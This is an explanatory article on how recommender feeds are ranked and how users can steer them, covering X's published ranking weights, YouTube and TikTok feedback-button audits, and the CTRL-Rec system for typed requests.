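# User control over recommender systems and algorithmic feeds

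## How a feed is ranked and where a user can step in

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, films, products) for a particular user, producing a list called a feed. Recommender systems fill the opening screens of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, the rows of films on Netflix and the suggestions in online shops. Most work by predicting whether each user will click, like, reply or keep watching. User control refers to the ways people can instead decide for themselves what counts as relevant. They can press a "not interested" button, pick topics, move sliders, type a request in ordinary language, or switch to a ranking that someone other than the platform wrote. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling.

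The earliest recommender systems relied on users to state their preferences. In GroupLens, a 1994 research system, readers of Usenet discussion groups scored articles from one to five, and the system predicted each reader's scores from those of people with similar tastes. A few years later, the Entree restaurant guide for Chicago let diners respond to a suggestion by requesting something similar but cheaper or quieter, a style of interface researchers call "critiquing". Both methods take effort, and most people rate very little. Every user produces clicks and viewing time without extra effort, so the large services came to rely on those instead.

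### Retrieval, ranking, re-ranking

A large platform has too many items to examine each one closely for each user, so it narrows them down in steps. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers and product designers, describes the usual sequence. After moderation has removed forbidden material, retrieval searches what may be billions of items, using a fast method that takes little computation, and returns a pool of candidates. Ranking scores each candidate and sorts them by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the sorted list for other goals, such as keeping one source from filling the screen.

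X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest case to follow because it published much of the code behind its "For You" feed in 2026. According to the documentation X (2026) released in May, a component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another named Phoenix searches all other posts. Filters then remove duplicates and posts that the user has already seen, that come from blocked accounts, or that contain muted words. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the fuller August code, reports that the system gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case a final round of safety checks removes some of the posts.

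X's re-ranking mostly multiplies scores by fixed percentages. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. A final step spaces out similar posts, giving up a little score for variety.

The order of the stages matters for user control because an item that retrieval misses never gets a score, and no later adjustment can bring it back.

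### The score

Most large systems rank by a weighted sum. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write it for a user u and an item i as:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Each fₖ is one signal, usually the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this item, and wₖ is its weight. Some signals don't depend on the user, such as the likelihood that a post breaks the platform's rules. A signal can also be the predicted answer to a survey question ("Is this item worth your time?"), so whether the feed favors clicks depends on the choice of signals and weights, not on the formula itself.

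*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, Antipov's (2026) report for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists X's weights of August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report to the moderators. X added a comment to the code explaining that each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take the action, not a count of other people's actions. Some readers were therefore wrong to conclude, by dividing 234 by 0.5, that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so on an average post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

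The model's predictions below, for three posts and one user, are invented. The first column of scores uses X's August weights. The second changes only the weight of a reply, from 5 to 1.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score, reply = 5 | Score, reply = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.062 |
| A thread on identifying birds | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
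| A political taunt | 0.04 | 0.060 | 0.004 | 0.147 | −0.093 |

For the taunt, the first sum is 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 − 43.2 × 0.004 = 0.147. Giving replies a weight of 5 puts the taunt first and the photo last. Lowering that weight to 1 reverses the order, even though the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same.

The platform sets the weights, typically by A/B test, as Carroll and colleagues note. Engineers randomly split users into groups, give each group different weights, and compare the results on the metrics the company cares about. Those metrics tend to be short-term. Moehring and colleagues point out that companies reward product teams for quick gains in usage, which suits a business that sells advertising. Users influence these tests only through their behaviour.

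The weights also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post from early December 2026, Mick, a user who goes through each release of the code, traced the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August through three intermediate values to −55.72, and put the weight on a like at 0.708. These figures are one enthusiast's reading. With those two values in the example and a reply still weighted at 5, the taunt drops from first place to last, scoring 0.105 against 0.111 for the photo and 0.115 for the thread.

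Some platforms train a neural network to produce the score directly. Even then, as Moehring and colleagues explain, someone has to decide how much each kind of past behaviour is worth before the network can learn from it. This moves the judgement about value to an earlier step, where it is harder to see or control with a slider.

### Embeddings and the two-tower model

A platform can feasibly compute dozens of predictions for a few thousand posts but not for every post, so retrieval needs a test of fit that takes less computation. The usual test relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, an item or a user, arranged so that similar things lie close together.

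Suppose the lists have two numbers, the first for cooking and the second for football. A user who mostly reads recipes might have the list (0.9, 0.2). The match between this user and an item is the dot product of their lists, found by multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results.

- A bread recipe at (0.8, 0.1) gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
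- A review of stadium food at (0.6, 0.6) gets 0.66.
- A match report at (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.27.

If retrieval keeps only the two highest-scoring items, it drops the match report before ranking begins. If the user's numbers then change to (0.2, 0.9), because their habits changed or because they asked for football, the match report rises to 0.83, the stadium food item stays at 0.66 and the recipe falls to 0.25. Retrieval now keeps the match report and the stadium food item, and drops the recipe.

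In a real system, an embedding has hundreds of numbers, which a neural network learns from data, and no single number has a clear meaning like "cooking". The small demonstration model that X released uses 256. X retrieves posts with a two-tower model. One network (a "tower") turns the user's details and engagement history into an embedding, a second does the same for posts, and the system fetches the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's. Because the post embeddings don't depend on the user, a platform can compute them in advance. When a request arrives, it only has to compute the user's embedding and the dot products, which are fast to calculate.

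This also explains why such a system is awkward to steer by hand. Users can change their embedding by behaving differently, but they cannot easily inspect and correct it, because none of its 256 numbers is labelled "less politics".

### What people do and what they say they want

Every quantity in the example so far came from behaviour. In economics, a revealed preference is what someone seems to want, based on what they do. A stated preference is what they say they want, through a setting, a survey answer or a typed request. The two often agree, but when they differ, a system that ranks by predicted engagement follows the revealed preference.

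When an X user writes an angry reply to a press release from a politician they can't stand, they become more likely to see press releases from the same camp, which they probably wouldn't have asked for. This is because replies are among the more heavily weighted actions a user can take. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users on their personal values and compared the answers with their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, the mismatch between users' behaviour and their values occurred in replies, though these made up only 6.8% of the interactions.

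Stated preferences are incomplete and can be hard to interpret, so behaviour can't be dismissed as noise. Carroll and colleagues observe that people put into words only a small part of what they like. A system has to infer the rest. Someone may also ask for long history documentaries and never watch one, and the data can't show whether that request is an aspiration worth serving or a passing fancy. Moehring and colleagues distinguish whether a preference is stated from other properties of a signal, such as how deliberate it was and how clear its meaning is. For example, a long comment takes effort and thought but can still come from somebody who hated the post.

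### The points at which a user can act

Controls that look alike on screen can work very differently. It helps to ask whether a control changes which items the system retrieves or only their order, whether it persists across screens, sessions and later behaviour, and who interprets it.

The earliest point where a user can step in is the choice of sources. On X, following an account adds its posts to Thunder's supply until the user unfollows it, and the system doesn't have to guess what the user meant. MySky, a custom feed for the social network Bluesky, gives users more control over sources. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows its sliders for how much to draw from followed accounts, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics the user has liked before, and what is popular. Both following and these sliders alter retrieval, though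 the "authors and topics" slider still relies on the system's guess about what those topics are.

Users who control the ranking weights can change the order of posts in a feed, but not which posts are considered. MySky, for example, has one slider for "engaging" and another for "constructive". The user sets how much "constructive" counts, while a model classifies which posts qualify. The large platforms mostly don't let users adjust these weights.

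Feedback on a single item, such as "not interested", is the control most people have encountered. The system has to infer whether the user objected to the subject, the author or the tone, or had just seen the post already. The model combines this feedback with many other signals, so it can affect both retrieval and ranking, but later clicks may outweigh it. The effect may also be delayed, because X can reuse a stored pool of scored candidates for three minutes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, on the 2023 code release, described the heavy weight on negative feedback as good news for anyone willing to spend time teaching the system. Carroll and colleagues cite less encouraging later research, which found that people seldom use such buttons and that the buttons often fail. Blocking an author, by contrast, filters out that author's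 posts entirely.

Topic lists let a user follow or exclude a whole subject, so they are broader than controls over individual posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which convened the *Better Feeds* group, argues that platforms should offer both, and its example of a topic control is muting all weight-loss content. Followed topics can help determine which posts the system retrieves, while exclusions usually act as filters. A muted word on X stays muted and involves almost no interpretation, so a user who mutes "diet" can still see a post about "my cutting phase". A topic label catches more, but it depends on a classifier to decide which posts belong under it.

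A typed request lets the user ask for something that no menu option covers. The request can enter the ranking formula as another weighted term, as in CTRL-Rec, and depending on the design it can affect retrieval or only the candidates already retrieved. The system also has to judge how long a request should apply, which is difficult because "something light" is about tonight, while "never recommend me war movies" is meant to last. A language model interprets the request and can misread it.

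A user can also switch to a different ranking, such as a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts or a feed built by a third party. This replaces the sources, weights and re-ranking all at once. A chronological feed needs no interpretation, though it favours whoever posts most often, as DiResta and Kramer note. A third party's feed reflects its builder's idea of what is good. The effect of switching depends largely on whether the app remembers the choice or returns to its own default the next time it opens.

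As a last resort, a user can reset the feed. TikTok introduced a reset in 2023, and Instagram announced one in late 2024. A reset sets aside the history from which the system infers interests, so it changes both which items are retrieved and their order, and the user doesn't have to explain what went wrong. But it leaves the weights unchanged, and the system starts inferring interests again from the first video the user lingers on.

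## YouTube's feedback buttons and the test of whether they work

YouTube has long given viewers four main ways to reject a video. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" are in the three-dot menu beside a recommendation. The dislike button is in the player, so the viewer has to open the video first. To remove a video from the watch history, the viewer has to find and delete it on a separate page. All four provide evidence that the recommender system weighs, whereas a muted word on X filters out every match.

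### Mozilla's experiment

In September 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?*, probably the largest independent test of these buttons. Its 22,722 volunteers installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations on YouTube. *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter on the experiment, explains that Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to five groups. Pressing the new button sent YouTube one of the four kinds of feedback in four of the groups and nothing in the fifth, the control group.

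The researchers then paired each rejected video with every video YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. For example, one volunteer rejected a list of the scariest twist endings in horror films and later got a list of the scariest opening scenes. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, research assistants judged 44,434 pairs by hand, and a machine learning model estimated similarity for the rest of the 162,983,496 pairs. In the control group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad.

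Mozilla based its main results on the pairs that the assistants judged. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, dislike 12% and "Not interested" 11%. The researchers had used an early version of the model to choose the pairs, rather than choosing them at random, so the percentages are good for comparing the groups but can't be used to work out how often an ordinary viewer sees something unwanted.

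Tubefilter (2022), a trade publication on online video, pointed out that the volunteers had selected themselves and that Mozilla's Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. Self-selection matters less than it might seem, since every group had the same kind of people. A more serious problem is that volunteers could keep watching videos like those they had rejected, or also press YouTube's own buttons. Either could make the groups look more alike. The effect Mozilla measured, amid everything else people do on YouTube, may therefore be well below the largest effect the buttons can have.

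### YouTube's reply

YouTube answered that Mozilla had expected too much of the feedback buttons. "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," a spokesperson said in a statement that 9to5Google reprinted, adding that such filtering could create echo chambers.

This doesn't apply to "Don't recommend channel", which targets a channel rather than a topic. In Mozilla's control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. With the button, the rate fell to about 0.1%, a large drop, but a viewer would expect zero. Mozilla could not rule out that some volunteers had returned to the channel through search, but it doubted that this explained every case. YouTube's help page about recommendations describes the choice as a signal that the viewer probably didn't enjoy the channel's content, which fits a heavy penalty better than a block.

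The reply also describes Mozilla's test as broader than it was. Two lists of scary film scenes have much more in common than two videos on the same topic, and a viewer who rejects the first list might reasonably hope not to get the second. But Mozilla's test can't show whether a determined user could remove a topic from their recommendations by pressing the button repeatedly, because its volunteers behaved as they liked. To study that, researchers have used automated accounts, whose every action they control.

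### Pressing the button again and again

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the most recent such audit, trained TikTok accounts on a topic by searching for it and then watching every video about it in the feed. After 200 videos, cooking had taken up 44.5% of one account's feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then copied trained accounts by replaying their viewing records to TikTok's servers, which let them test different behavior on accounts with identical histories.

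In a first trial, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for account copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The copies that pressed the button had watched the video first, so TikTok received both a view and a rejection, and the rejection counted for more. In fifteen further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten and about as much in the other five.

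The effect did not always last. After a rejection phase of 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching everything on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues recorded a "relapse" when such an account got significantly more of the topic than a twin that went on rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 for those that had pressed the button. A relapse on cooking could be what the user wants, since people change their minds. One of the five sports betting accounts that had pressed the button also relapsed, which is harder to defend because someone may have pressed it expecting to be tempted later.

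Liu, Wu and Resnick ran a similar test on YouTube in August 2022, just before Mozilla published, and reported it in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). They had each account watch 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the political right. Each account was then used to repeat one action up to 40 times. Pressing "Not interested" cut the topic's share of the homepage by 88% on average. For antitheism, the share fell from 42% to 2%.

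The table shows these results beside Mozilla's, along with the share of American adults who knew each control existed, from a survey of 300 people by Liu and colleagues.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Cut in topic's homepage share (Liu and colleagues) | Users aware of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
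| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% | 94% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |

"Not interested" came last in Mozilla's study and first in Liu's, probably in large part because of the number of presses. Liu's accounts rejected the same subject repeatedly and watched nothing in between, which few people would do. The studies also measured different things. Accounts that used "Don't recommend channel" got almost nothing more from the channels they had rejected, but they kept getting the same topic from new channels. Liu and colleagues counted those recommendations as failures. This difference in measurement can't fully explain the rankings, because "Don't recommend channel" also came first in Mozilla's data when the two videos were from different channels. The 88% figure also comes from a small sample, with five accounts for each topic and button and ten homepage recommendations per account.

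YouTube's reply is fairly accurate for a single press. On the homepage, though, forty presses on one subject came close to the topic filter that YouTube said it didn't offer. None of the actions significantly affected the recommendations beside a video, where Mozilla also found the buttons weaker. Past objections probably have less effect there because YouTube bases those recommendations mainly on the video now playing.

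All these figures can go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Data obtained from TikTok also suggested that its system may ignore explicit actions by automated accounts in some set-ups. In Kaplan's audit, the button presses clearly registered, but the audit covers only one period and three topics.

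### Why one click is a weak signal

Viewers who press "Not interested" don't say why. The person who rejected the list of horror endings may dislike horror, dislike lists, or be avoiding spoilers. On televisions, according to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*, viewers can add a reason, but the choices are that they have already watched the video, don't like it, or don't want the channel, none of which mentions subject or tone.

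The two-number embeddings from the previous section show what the missing reason costs. The user stood at (0.9, 0.2), mostly cooking with a little football, and the review of stadium food at (0.6, 0.6). Suppose the user rejects the review because they are tired of football, and the system responds by subtracting a fifth of the review's numbers from the user's. (The rule is invented; real systems learn their own.) The user moves to (0.78, 0.08), and the matches change as follows:

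- The bread recipe falls from 0.74 to 0.63.
- The stadium food review falls from 0.66 to 0.52.
- The match report falls from 0.27 to 0.15.

Cooking now counts for less, though the user never objected to it. Because the order is the same, a retrieval stage that keeps the top two items still returns the review unless a separate filter removes it. A bigger step would push the review down faster, but it would also do more damage whenever the system had inferred the wrong reason for the rejection. Several rejections can narrow down the reason if the user rejects all kinds of football videos and keeps watching recipes. This may be part of why 40 presses did so much more than one.

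Feedback clicks are also scarce compared with everything else the system records. The volunteers in Mozilla's study cared enough about their recommendations to install an extension, yet those who had only YouTube's own controls gave about 37 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched.

Most users use the controls far less. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven major platforms. Most of the platforms said that at most a few percent of users actively use controls other than following accounts. The paper also collects public evidence of low use. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. At Meta, only 0.72% of people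 hid their like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

Low use doesn't show that people are content with their feeds. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed, and TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press. When Mozilla put a one-click button on every video, feedback rose from 37 to 80 pieces per 1,000 videos. A few very heavy users made that comparison too noisy to be statistically significant, but without them there was a significant rise from 23 to 50. The volunteers with the button did not watch less. One platform at the workshop had raised participation as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find and prompting people to use them.

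Even rarely used feedback buttons can be valuable when a platform combines responses from many users. Facebook trained a model on presses of the small "X" in the corner of posts to predict which posts each user would dismiss. By Facebook's own measurements, using that prediction in ranking raised the share of posts that users called worth their time by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. Pressing the X may therefore improve other people's feeds more than the user's own. Groups can also abuse these signals by rejecting or reporting posts they want to bury, so some platforms limit how much the signals count.

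### What YouTube has changed

YouTube has since acknowledged some of this ambiguity. In December 2025 it began testing a button that merged dislike and "Not interested" on Shorts, its short-video feed, after finding that most people used the two interchangeably, according to Android Central's *YouTube Shorts starts a 'dislike' test*. In June 2026 it began removing the dislike button from Shorts, explaining in its announcement that a dislike could mean anything from "poor audio quality" to "not my cup of tea". Viewers who press "Not interested" on a Short can now also give specific reasons, according to Net Influencer, which directly supplies the missing information if they take the extra step.

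The larger change is that users can type requests for what they want to see. In November 2025 YouTube began testing "Your custom feed", which a company statement quoted by Social Media Today described as a way to update existing Home recommendations with a simple prompt. X and Instagram were building similar tools. The version YouTube released instead keeps each request in its own feed. *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it began rolling out on October 22, 2026 to signed-in viewers in the United States who use YouTube in English. Users can type a request such as "guided meditations under 10 minutes" and save the resulting feed at the top of the Home page. Premium members can keep up to eight feeds, and other users can keep up to three.

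Viewers can specify a topic, a length and a mood in a sentence, but not with a button. Writing one takes more effort, though, and participants at the 2024 workshop doubted that people who rarely press a button would write to an assistant. On YouTube, a request expires after 30 days without use. The feature also disappears if the viewer turns off watch history, so people who have opted out of behavioural tracking can't use it to state their preferences instead.

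A custom feed also doesn't correct the main Home feed, because the user's request applies only to the custom feed. During the test, YouTube told users on its help page that videos watched in a custom feed would enter their ordinary watch history and might influence Home. A viewer who wants fewer horror lists on Home still has to reject them one at a time.

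## CTRL-Rec: typed requests in an embedding-based recommender

CTRL-Rec, a research system from October 2025, adds a user's typed request to the score that orders the main feed, whereas YouTube keeps requests for a custom feed separate from the Home feed. Carroll and colleagues tested CTRL-Rec on films because few other fields have large public datasets recent enough for real users to judge. The method suits any service that ranks items by a weighted sum.

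Such a sum needs a number for each pair of user and item, and a request like "funny and witty but not mean" isn't about any particular item. CTRL-Rec supplies the number by estimating v(u, i, r), which is how satisfied user u would be with item i after typing request r. The new score is:

score(u, i, r) = score_base(u, i) + w_control × v(u, i, r)

The base score is the platform's existing weighted sum, and w_control determines how far the stated preference can override it. A platform could set this weight itself, as it does the others, or let users choose it, as Carroll and colleagues note.

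### Training a fast model to imitate a slow one

The obvious way to estimate v is to ask a large language model about every item. MovieLens, the public dataset of film ratings that the researchers used, has about 87,000 films, so a single request would take 87,000 calls to the model. Carroll and colleagues instead used language models in advance, to produce training data:

1. Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film, covering its plot, themes and tone, who might enjoy it, and any content that might make it unsuitable.
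2. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote requests that MovieLens users might plausibly make. These fell into ten categories, including passing moods ("want to cry"), standing rules, comparisons ("like Blade Runner but comedic") and logical filters ("Horror from 1990s BUT NOT zombies").
3. Llama 3.1 70B rated how well randomly chosen films matched the requests, on a scale from 1 to 5.

To get finer scores than whole numbers, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. If Llama put 10% on a 3, 60% on a 4 and 30% on a 5, the film scored 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. The process yielded 220,000 simulated judgements.

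The researchers then trained two embedding models on these judgements. One, f, turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, and the other, g, does the same for an item. Training adjusts both until their dot product comes close to Llama's score:

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

This is distillation, in which a small, fast model learns to imitate the judgements of a large, slow one. The small model also copies the large model's mistakes, including any scores a real user would dispute.

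A platform can compute the item embeddings beforehand, so each request requires only one new embedding and a set of dot products. Carroll and colleagues estimate that with ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, this would be at least 100 million times more efficient than querying the large model about each item.

Given the request "Movies with a green ogre" and no viewing history, the system returned *Shrek 2*, *Shrek*, *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. The first two are right, but the others are family adventures without a green ogre, and they ranked above two further *Shrek* sequels. An embedding search returns the nearest items, whether or not they satisfy the request. This is more of a drawback for a request with a definite answer than for a looser one such as "Movies with inclement weather", which returned *The Day After Tomorrow* and *The Perfect Storm*.

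### Why the request reaches retrieval

A language model that re-ranks a feed at serving time, as in Meta's Shape Your Feed, can analyze each post closely, but it can only reorder posts that retrieval has already fetched. For the earlier user with a cooking habit, retrieval kept a bread recipe and a review of stadium food but dropped a match report. If this user asks for football, the re-ranker can put the stadium food review first, but it can't show the match report.

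CTRL-Rec has the same form as a two-tower retrieval model, so it can search the entire catalog. Suppose the request for football becomes the embedding (0.1, 0.9). Its dot product is 0.82 with the match report, 0.60 with the stadium food item and 0.17 with the recipe, so a search for the top two returns the match report and the stadium food item.

The search can also take habits into account if the engagement model is a two-tower model too, because its score is then a dot product, say p(u) · q(i). The sum of two dot products equals a single dot product of longer lists. Here the user's list is p(u) followed by w_control × f(u, r), and the item's list is q(i) followed by g(i). A platform could then retrieve by habit and request together, with the kind of index it already has.

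Evidence from a working platform indicates that this stage matters. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the editable list of interests behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm" screen. When a user adds an interest, Instagram searches for matching candidates, boosts them in ranking and can reserve a few top positions for them. The researchers switched off these mechanisms cumulatively for randomly chosen groups of users, and measured the share of new interests that led to at least one matching video later the same day. That share fell by 8.7 percentage points when they removed the ranking boost, 11.1 when they removed the reserved positions and 13.7 when they removed the candidate search. The size of each drop depends on the order of removal, so these figures don't strictly rank the three mechanisms, but a newly added interest clearly benefits from its own supply of candidates.

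### What a weight of 0.995 means

In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues did not add the two scores directly. Doing so worked worse, probably because the scores were distributed very differently, so that the extreme values of one could swamp the other. Instead, they sorted all the films once by engagement score and once by fit with the request, and averaged each film's two positions. The request had a weight of 0.995 and engagement the remaining 0.005:

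combined = 0.995 × request rank + 0.005 × engagement rank

A lower number is better. This looks as if engagement hardly counts, but take two films:

- One is 50th for the request and 40,000th for engagement. It scores 49.75 + 200 = 249.75.
- The other is 200th for the request and 500th for engagement. It scores 199 + 2.5 = 201.5, and wins.

With 87,000 films, a film that ranks last for engagement gets 435 points added to its score, enough to outweigh a lead of about 437 places in the request ranking. A film that fits the request poorly can't reach the top through engagement alone, but the order of the few hundred best matches still depends heavily on the user's habits.

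The same weight would behave differently on a platform with a billion posts, where last place for engagement would add five million points and a perfect match could lose to a post millions of places below it. Using ranks also rules out the shortcut of joining the lists, because an item's rank depends on every other item and no platform can precompute it for each new request. A large service would more likely fetch some candidates that match the request and others that match the user's habits, then combine the ranks within that pool. The film experiments sorted the full catalogue, so they didn't test this arrangement.

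### Steering one user's feed toward another's

Carroll and colleagues first simulated reachability, meaning which feeds a user could get with the controls available. They picked random pairs of MovieLens users and tried to turn the first user's top ten films into the second's. They measured the distance between the two lists by comparing the average embedding of the films in each.

The baseline was the genre and decade filters on Letterboxd, a social network for rating films. A program tried combinations of the most common genres and decades in the target list and kept the best. For CTRL-Rec, Gemini simulated the user. It compared the current recommendations with the target, typed a request, checked the result and tried again, up to three times. It did this from several starting points, with all, some or none of the best filters switched on.

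Filters alone closed most of the gap between users with very different tastes. Adding typed requests cut the remaining distance by up to about 45% for distant pairs and about 30% for close ones. The lists also generally had more films in common, except in one group of distant pairs.

This measures what the control could do for a skilled user. Gemini was given the target list, while a person who wants better recommendations usually can't name the ten films in advance. Gemini also had several attempts from each starting point, and only the best one counted.

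### Nineteen Letterboxd users

Carroll and colleagues tested the system with 19 Letterboxd users, loading each person's own ratings into it. Participants spent eight minutes looking for their ideal recommendations with only filters, and eight minutes with filters plus a box for typed requests. The researchers varied which version came first. Participants could mark a film "Interested" or "Watched", and afterwards they rated each version from 1 to 7.

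| Measure | With typed requests | Filters only | q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to control | 5.4 | 4.4 | 0.039 |
| Easy to express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.039 |
| Took a lot of effort | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.268 |
| Found the filters valuable | 4.2 | 6.1 | 0.006 |
| Share of films marked "Interested" | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.308 |
| Share of films marked "Watched" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.027 |

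The q-value is a p-value adjusted for testing seven measures at once, and values below 0.05 count as significant. The largest difference was in how well people could express what they wanted, which is unsurprising because the alternative was a menu of genres and decades. The fall in already watched films means that typed requests took people further from what they knew. This result is more informative because it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the interface.

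Participants used the text box in ways that a menu doesn't allow. One asked for films that he and his partner could enjoy together. Another wrote a detailed request, then decided she didn't want exactly that and made it vaguer.

According to the paper, typed requests improved control and satisfaction "without reducing engagement", but the claim about engagement is stronger than the data support. The difference in "Interested" marks was 0.02 in favor of typed requests, a seventh of the baseline, and the test could not distinguish it from chance (p = 0.825). The study could also have missed a loss of that size, which would matter to any platform. If people marked only films they had not yet seen, the small advantage nearly disappears, because about one in six unseen films got an "Interested" mark in both versions.

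Pressing "Interested" is also not the same as watching a film. Eight minutes is too short to tell whether people finish what they choose, return the next day, or stop typing requests once the novelty wears off. Participants had come to search for films, whereas most people open a social media app without a particular task in mind. Participants also knew which version had the new feature. They were mostly young film enthusiasts, with an average age of 27, recruited partly through university channels and personal connections.

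The study compared CTRL-Rec with filters, so it supports typed requests in general more than CTRL-Rec's particular design. A slower system that queried a language model about every film might have pleased the participants just as much, so the case for distillation is that it takes less computation.

### "No war films" and "half of each"

The large model processes a request and a film description together, so it can check one against the other. The distilled system converts each into a list of numbers separately, then compares them only by taking a dot product. This works better for some kinds of request than for others.

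Requests to exclude content are a well-documented problem. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to users' text profiles saying the user did not want a certain genre or kind of content, such as films in which the dog dies. They then ranked 100 films, half of which had the unwanted trait, and measured the chance that a film with the trait ranked above one without it. When a language model scored each film, the added sentence lowered this chance by 0.027. With an off-the-shelf embedding model, it raised the chance by 0.047, moving films with the unwanted trait up the ranking. When the sentence asked for more of the trait, the embedding model did better than the language model. It seems to have responded to the mention of a topic, largely regardless of whether the user wanted it.

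Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, found the same weakness in document search. They ran 3,452 queries that excluded a subject, such as a question about one airport "without bringing up" another. With four embedding models, the document about the excluded subject appeared in the top five results between 73% and 89% of the time.

The cooking and football numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose a user types "food, but no football", and the model, noticing both words, produces (0.7, 0.5). The stadium food review then scores 0.72, the recipe 0.61 and the match report 0.52, so the top result is partly about football. Kim and colleagues' remedy is to have a language model pick out the excluded part, embed it separately and subtract a share of its score. With "football" at (0.1, 0.9) and a share of 0.3, the recipe comes first with 0.56, the stadium food gets 0.54 and the match report 0.27. (The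 real method also rescales the scores before subtracting.)

In their tests, subtracting 0.2 of the score made the excluded document appear about 20 percentage points less often, with almost no loss of correct answers. Subtracting the full score nearly eliminated the document, but the share of correct answers found fell from about 94% to between 78% and 84%. Some of the lost answers mentioned the excluded subject only in passing, such as a film page that lists an actor the user wanted to avoid.

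Dot products can handle a simple exclusion. If the model had turned the request into (0.9, −0.5), the recipe would have scored 0.67, the stadium food 0.24 and the match report −0.36. Getting a model to produce such an embedding is difficult, but training helps. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) rewrote film profiles so that "enjoys horror" became "dislikes horror". A model trained only on descriptions of what people liked did not consistently reduce the unwanted genre, but one trained on both likes and dislikes did. CTRL-Rec's training data included exclusions, and its answer to a request for films like *Her* "but not about AI" began with *Garden State* and *Once*, neither of which is about AI. This is encouraging, but neither of CTRL-Rec's experiments tested exclusions separately.

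Item descriptions can have the same problem. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared passages that differed mainly in whether they made a claim or its opposite. Two current embedding models gave both versions almost the same score. A film described as having "no graphic violence" may therefore be embedded close to one described as graphically violent.

A summary may also leave out the detail that the user cares about. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, even the language model barely moved films in which the dog dies, because it saw only a title and a short description. When the researchers added to each description whether the content warning applied, the average effect of asking to avoid films with that warning rose from 0.017 to 0.172. CTRL-Rec computes its item embeddings before anyone types a request, so it depends on the summary's writer having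 anticipated the request.

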